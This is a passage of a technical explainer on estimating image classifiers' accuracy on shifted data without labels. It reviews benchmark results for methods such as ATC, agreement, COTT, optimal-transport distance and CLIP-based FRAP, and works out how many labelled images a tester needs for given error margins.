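ODP-Bench, published in October 2025, shows how common such failures are. Yu and colleagues applied ten methods to 1,444 trained models on the benchmark's 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. A correlation of 1 means the method ranked the models perfectly, and they counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

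Besides ATC and difference of confidences, the methods include agreement and COTT, which both did well overall. Agreement uses the share of images on which two models predict the same class, which needs no labels. Plotting this share on the new domain against its value on the original one often gives the same line as plotting accuracy does. COTT compares the classes a model predicts on the new domain with the true class frequencies of the original one.

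The table averages the correlations over the image sets of each type. The nine-method column leaves out a method whose score falls as accuracy rises.

| Type of shift | Image sets | Nine methods | ATC | Difference of confidences | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruption | 4 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Style | 5 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Data collection | 7 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
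| Camera location | 3 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| One hard subgroup | 3 | -0.06 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.04 | -0.85 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. The best methods, such as ATC and COTT, also do fairly well on changes of style, so the conclusion describes them less accurately than it describes the typical method. No method was effective on the wildlife photographs in iWildCam or TerraInc.

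Averages also hide large differences within a type. Among the data collection sets, ATC had a correlation of 0.99 on ImageNetV2 but only 0.30 on Camelyon17, the tumour task with a new hospital. Agreement had a correlation of -0.64 on Camelyon17, where accuracy on familiar hospitals does not predict accuracy on the new one. Nine of the ten methods were effective on NICO++, which changes the backgrounds of photographs. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because a new background changes the image far more than it changes the link between the image and its label.

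In the last row, each test set is the subgroup on which models do worst, such as the blond men in CelebA, so all of its images have the same label. COTT assumes that class frequencies change little, which may explain its strongly negative correlations. To check whether small groups are a problem in themselves, Yu and colleagues ranked models on each of the seven PACS classes separately. Average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so they attribute the problem to the misleading cues rather than group size.

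Many earlier papers reported correlations above 0.95, partly because some compared only models of the same design. ODP-Bench compares models of different designs, as someone choosing among available models has to. But rank correlation doesn't measure how well a method estimates the size of the drop. A method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 30 points can still rank the models perfectly.

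### Measuring the distance between domains

Entropy uses only the new images. We can instead measure how far they are from the original ones. *Test-time Assessment of a Model's Performance on Unseen Domains via Optimal Transport* (Mehra, Zhang and Hamm, 2024) does this with optimal transport, which finds the way to match one set of points to another with the smallest total distance.

1. Take a small sample of labelled original images and a sample of unlabelled new ones.
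2. For each pair of an original and a new image, calculate the distance between their features in the frozen network.
3. Add the distance between the original image's label and the classifier's probabilities for the new image.
4. Match the two samples so that the average cost is as low as possible. That average is the distance between the domains.

Suppose each sample has two images. The cost of matching original image 1 is 1 with new image 1 and 4 with new image 2. For original image 2, the costs are 5 and 2, respectively. Pairing 1 with 1 and 2 with 2 gives an average cost of 1.5, and the other pairing gives 4.5. The distance is the smaller average, 1.5.

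Mehra and colleagues compared this distance with mean entropy on PACS and on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections. The table gives each measure's average correlation with accuracy. Higher entropy and greater distance should both go with lower accuracy, so the ideal correlation is -1.

| Task | Entropy | Transport distance |
|---|---|---|
| Predict one model's accuracy on several new domains | -0.36 | -0.86 |
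| Choose the best original domain to train on | -0.53 | -0.93 |
| Choose the best network design | -0.35 | -0.51 |

The distance is much better than entropy at comparing domains, but only moderately good at comparing networks. Converting the distance into an accuracy estimate would require labelled results from several other domains. Step 3 uses the classifier's own predictions, so confident errors can make a domain look closer than it is.

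### A second opinion from a large pretrained model

Another approach uses outside knowledge. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present FRAP, a method that checks a classifier against CLIP, a model trained on captioned images.

1. Run both models on the new images.
2. Choose the CLIP temperature that brings its probabilities closest to the classifier's. CLIP's raw similarities give nearly uniform probabilities.
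3. Average the two sets of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
4. Score the image by multiplying the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged one and adding up the products. The score is high when the classifier is confident and CLIP agrees.
5. Set a cut-off on validation images and count the new images above it, as in ATC.

The team tested the method on 18 groups of shifted images. The first column of results gives the average error over all 18. The other two columns give the average separately for the four groups based on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and for the remaining 14.

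| Method | All 18 groups | CIFAR groups | Other 14 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of confidences | 12.70 points | 15.06 | 12.03 |
| ATC with confidence | 8.45 | 14.56 | 6.70 |
| COTT | 6.72 | 11.98 | 5.22 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 | 5.20 | 6.91 |

FRAP has the lowest average error, but its whole advantage comes from the CIFAR groups. On the rest it did slightly worse than ATC and clearly worse than COTT. Its error rose to 7.32 points when SigLIP, a similar model, replaced CLIP. Replacing CLIP's probabilities with random ones gave an error of 8.10, so CLIP's knowledge reduced the error by about 1.6 points. Treating CLIP's predictions as the correct labels gave an error of 10.32. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited by how well the outside model handles the new images, which is a concern for specialised images such as medical scans.

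### How many images to label

A few labels are enough to match an average error of 6.5 points. If a classifier's true accuracy is 70%, its accuracy on 31 randomly chosen labelled images will also be off by 6.5 points on average. Matching the best result from Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2.93 points, would take about 156 images. The labelled sample's error is also due to chance alone, with no bias from the shift, and the tester can calculate how large it is likely to be.

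The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error for accuracy. The last column does the same for log likelihood, assuming that the scores of individual images have a standard deviation of 2 nats.

| Labelled images | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 70% | Accuracy 90% | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±9.0 | ±5.9 | ±0.39 nats |
| 400 | ±4.9 | ±4.5 | ±2.9 | ±0.20 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±2.8 | ±1.9 | ±0.12 |

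Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. The margins for log likelihood are less reliable, because a sample of 100 can easily miss the rare confident errors that dominate the mean. Similarly, if the classifier makes no errors on 100 images, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

These numbers do not depend on how large the classifier is or how severe the shift is. In general, according to *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026), the number of fresh labelled images needed grows as ln(1/δ)/α², where α is the tolerated error and δ the chance of exceeding it. For accuracy, Hoeffding's inequality gives ln(2/δ)/(2α²), or 738 images for an error of at most 5 points with 95% certainty. The 400 in the table is lower because it uses a normal approximation instead of a worst-case guarantee. The same paper proves that unlimited unlabelled images cannot make up for too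 few labelled ones when the only labels are ones the developer could already use for training.

Reporting results for each class separately requires more labels. If 5% of the images show a rare disease, a random sample of 400 contains about 20 of them. If the classifier detects 80% of these cases, the standard error of the detection rate is about 9 percentage points. Han and colleagues find a similar requirement for prediction sets, where the number of labels needed per class grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error. Labeling extra images from the rare class often takes less work than enlarging the random sample, but the tester then has to correct for that class's higher share when calculating overall accuracy.

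Label-free estimates can still reduce the number of labels a tester needs. Suppose ATC marks 74% of 10,000 new images as correctly classified, and the tester labels 400 of them at random. Among those 400, ATC marked 12% as correct when the classifier was wrong and 3% as wrong when it was right, so its estimate was 9 points too high. The corrected estimate is 65%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. Using the 400 labels alone would give a standard error of 2.4 points, and reaching 1.9 would take about 640 labels. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of correction with a rule for choosing which images to label. Its estimates stay unbiased, and its confidence intervals reached the intended coverage with substantially fewer labels than existing methods needed.

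For most transfer tests, labelling 400 images is a reasonable default. At ten seconds each, this takes a little over an hour, though medical images take much longer. One hundred images are enough to tell whether accuracy has collapsed from 95% to 70%, and 1,000 are worth labelling when a decision depends on a difference of a few percentage points. The tester should choose the images at random from the whole new domain, because labelling only the easy or interesting ones brings back the bias that the labels were meant to remove.
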